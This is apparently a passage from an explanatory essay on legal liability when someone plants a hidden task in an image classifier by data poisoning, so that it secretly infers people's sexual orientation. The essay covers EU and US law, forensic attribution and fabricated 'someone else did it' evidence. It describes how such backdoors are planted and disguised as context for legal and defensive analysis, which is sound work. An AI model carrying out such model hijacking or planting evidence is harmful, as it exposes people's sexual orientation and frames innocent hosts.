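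Controllers and the companies that process data for them must also keep the data reasonably secure. In December 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the court ruled that a successful attack doesn't in itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove it was adequate. The firm would have to explain what it knew about the model's origin and what checks it made, even though nobody could expect those checks to find every hidden task.

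The firm must report a personal data breach to the authorities within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend this to 96 hours and to require reports only for high-risk breaches. The hidden task probably does not count as a breach, because the attacker already has the portraits and takes nothing from the firm's files. A model that leaks its training data or its users' passwords would be a clearer case of a breach.

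### Does a hub's exemption cover models?

Under the Digital Services Act, companies that store information for their users aren't liable for illegal content they don't know about, as long as they act quickly once they do. Authorities also can't require them to monitor everything they store. A model hub stores files at the request of the people who publish them, and weights are information, so the exemption plausibly covers a hub that hosts a hijacked classifier. The AI Act doesn't change this exemption. The hub would lose its protection if it received a convincing report of the hidden task and kept the model online.

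This exemption would give the firm with the photo sorter little protection, even though the firm is a "host" in the everyday sense, because it chose the classifier and runs it as its own service. The exemption might cover the pictures that users upload for storage, but the firm's model, not a user, produces the labels.

A hub can't rely on the hosting exemption for everything. *Russmedia* (2025) concerned a false advertisement, posted by a user on an online marketplace, that offered a woman's sexual services. The Court of Justice found that the marketplace was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement and couldn't use the older version of the exemption to avoid its GDPR duties. A hub that offered a model containing recoverable private photographs might face a similar argument. The argument is weaker for the photo sorter, since its file needn't contain anyone's portrait in recoverable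 form.

### Compensation for a defective model

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if no one proves they were at fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and explicitly covers software and AI systems, including those that run in the cloud. The firm would count as the manufacturer of the photo sorter, but not of the classifier inside it. A person who publishes software for free and outside any commercial activity isn't liable under the directive, but a firm that builds that software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

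An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Cryptographic proofs that some backdoors are undetectable could become useful evidence for the defence. They would help less with an attack like Chameleon, because the owner might have found traces of it by comparing labels with pictures.

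The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't compensate for a violation of privacy or for discrimination alone. A man who lost his job because the classifier labelled him gay would have no claim under it unless he also became ill. He could claim under the GDPR, which compensates distress and financial loss, but only from a controller or a company processing data on its behalf. Either can avoid paying by proving that it was in no way responsible. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make other claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

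### American law

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. A visitor to a public tool has permission to send it pictures. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are entitled to obtain information don't exceed their access merely by using it for an improper purpose. That makes it hard to use this part of the law to prosecute someone who sends the tool disguised portraits.

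Another part covers anyone who knowingly sends a program, code or information and by doing so intentionally damages a computer without authorization. "Damage" includes impairing the integrity of a program or data, so prosecutors could argue that poisoned pictures impair a model's integrity. The defence would reply that the model does its job as well as before, which hijackers take great care to ensure. It would also matter whether the owner had invited the public to contribute pictures.

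When a fraudster obtains nothing but the use of a computer, as in parasitic computing, the act's fraud provision applies only if that use is worth more than $5,000 in a year. At the lowest hosting price that Salem and colleagues cite, a hidden task running all year would use about $960 of computing, far below the threshold. At the highest price, it would pass $5,000 after about 85 days. Even then, prosecutors would have to show unauthorized access.

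Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. A hub could invoke it for a model that a user uploaded. The photo sorter's firm would have more difficulty invoking it, because the firm's own system produced the label. During the argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that the protection doesn't reach content that an AI system generates, but the Supreme Court decided the case without settling this. Section 230 doesn't protect anyone from federal criminal charges.

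No US federal law bans guessing people's sexual orientation from their faces. Some states have relevant laws, and Illinois lets people sue companies that collect scans of their faces without consent. The damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, so a firm that took reasonable care has a defence. A court would have to decide whether a firm "collects" a scan when a stranger sends it a disguised portrait.

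A discussion draft circulating in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place more of the burden on developers. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. An honest developer does not intend a task that an outsider planted. But the bill is aimed at the most advanced AI systems, so it probably would not cover a small image classifier, though it might cover an agent that steals credentials.

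### Proving that somebody else did it

Suppose a newspaper accuses the firm of running a secret sexuality detector. The firm first needs to establish whether someone planted a hidden task in the classifier. Showing that certain inputs make it sort people by sexual orientation doesn't prove that someone did, because an accuser can design such inputs for a clean model, as researchers did for other tasks in experiments on adversarial reprogramming.

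An accuser can also find a pattern in meaningless answers. An accuser might send 20 portraits, split evenly between two sexual orientations, to a ten-label classifier whose answers have nothing to do with orientation, and get each label back twice. Two people with the same label will share an orientation about half the time. If the accuser decides what each label means only after seeing the answers, they can get both people right when the orientations match and one right when they differ, so the classifier will seem about 75% accurate on average. A fair test would fix the meaning of each label first, use new portraits, and run the same portraits through a clean model for comparison.

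If the hidden task is real, the firm can try to show when it entered the model. A firm that downloaded a finished classifier can compare the file's cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint, with the hash of the copy on the hub. A match shows that the firm didn't alter the weights. A firm that trained the model itself can look for the poisoned pictures, find out who supplied them and retrain without them. If the hidden task disappears, those pictures were very likely the cause.

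The firm's query logs could show that the disguised portraits came from outside the company. But data protection law requires companies not to keep personal data longer than necessary, and a firm that deletes uploads after a day to protect privacy may destroy the evidence that would clear it.

The person who reveals the hidden task also deserves attention. Using the task in an attack like Chameleon requires the disguising network and the label mapping, so anyone who can demonstrate it on new portraits either took part in the attack, got these tools from someone who did, or discovered the task through extensive research and can explain how.

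A guilty firm could prepare the same evidence in advance. It could publish the hijacked classifier under a false name, download it, and later point to the matching fingerprints, or it could use an anonymous account to add poisoned pictures to its own dataset. Investigators would then have to examine more than the model, including payments, messages, the account's history and who benefited from the answers. For example, a firm that bought advertising based on people's sexual orientation would find it difficult to explain why a stranger had given it a model that could infer sexual orientation.

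Courts have heard similar disputes over ordinary malware. In 2003 a British court cleared Julian Green of possessing indecent images of children after an expert found that his computer contained 11 Trojan horses, programs that give outsiders control of a machine. That year a London jury also acquitted Aaron Caffrey, a teenager accused of an attack that disrupted computers at the Port of Houston. Investigators found no Trojan on his computer, but Caffrey said it must have erased itself.

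In 2012, Japanese police arrested four people for threats sent from their computers, and two of them confessed. All four were innocent, because somebody had used malware to send the threats. The police then arrested Yusuke Katayama, who claimed that malware had framed him too. While he was on bail and in court, an email arrived from someone who claimed to be the real culprit. Katayama had scheduled it on a phone that officers had watched him bury by a river. He admitted everything and got eight years in prison. Because malware really had framed the first four people, it was a convenient false explanation for Katayama to use.

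A hidden task is in some ways harder to judge than a Trojan, which is a separate program that an expert can identify and take apart. The hidden task shares its weights with the original task, and an expert may be unable to say which weights belong to it or when they changed. But a hidden task can't erase itself the way Caffrey said his Trojan had, so the evidence stays in the file unless someone retrains or replaces the model. A firm accused of hosting one should therefore take the model offline but keep an exact copy of the weights.

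The result may depend on the kind of proceeding. Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a plausible claim that someone else poisoned the model may be enough for an acquittal. In a data protection dispute, the firm has to show that it took proper care, so a firm with no records might lose even if it had been acquitted in the criminal case.

### Should an innocent host pay anyway?

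Under a negligence rule, the host pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Economists often describe a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. For a test that looks for hidden tasks, this means

B < d · p · L,

where B is the cost of the test, d the chance that it finds a hidden task if there is one, p the chance that the model contains one, and L the harm that would follow. If one model in a thousand is hijacked, the harm is $1 million and the test finds a tenth of hidden tasks, the host should spend up to $100 on it. If no test works, d is zero and the host needn't test at all. The people harmed would then get nothing from it.

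Strict liability makes the host pay whether or not it was careful. The host in this example expects to pay p · L, or $1,000, for every model it uses. A supplier with only one hijacked model in 10,000 would reduce this to $100, so the host would pay up to $900 more for each of that supplier's models, even if no test can find a hidden task. A court applying the negligence rule could also ask whether the host chose its supplier carefully, but judges would struggle to say how much more the host should have paid for a trustworthy one.

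Fairness is another reason for strict liability. The host earns money from the model and can insure itself or demand guarantees from its supplier. The person whose orientation the classifier guessed never agreed to anything, may not know which company ran the model, and is unlikely to find the poisoner.

For model hijacking, the most important objection to strict liability is that it helps an attacker who wants to hurt the host. The calculation above treats p as a fixed risk, like the chance of a storm. But someone who plants a task to frame a competitor chooses the target, and will find the attack more attractive if the victim automatically has to pay.

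Strict liability would also burden small companies and people who share models for free. A large company can pay for a trusted supplier and survive a $1 million claim. A small one might stop using open models, or it might go bankrupt, and then the victim would still get nothing.

These objections are stronger against punishment than against compensation. Fining or convicting an innocent host does nothing for the victim and gives an attacker who framed the host the intended result. Compensation at least reaches the person who was harmed, and insurance can cover it. A reasonable compromise would fine only hosts who knew or were careless, and require commercial hosts to compensate third parties regardless of fault, up to an insurable limit. The host could then recover the money from a supplier who had guaranteed the model's history. Excluding claimants who took part in the attack would remove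 the most direct way to profit from it.

European law already works partly like this for physical injury, but the most likely victims of a hidden face classifier suffer other kinds of harm. If the host and trainer were careful and nobody can identify the attacker, someone the photo sorter exposed as gay may be unable to claim compensation from anyone.
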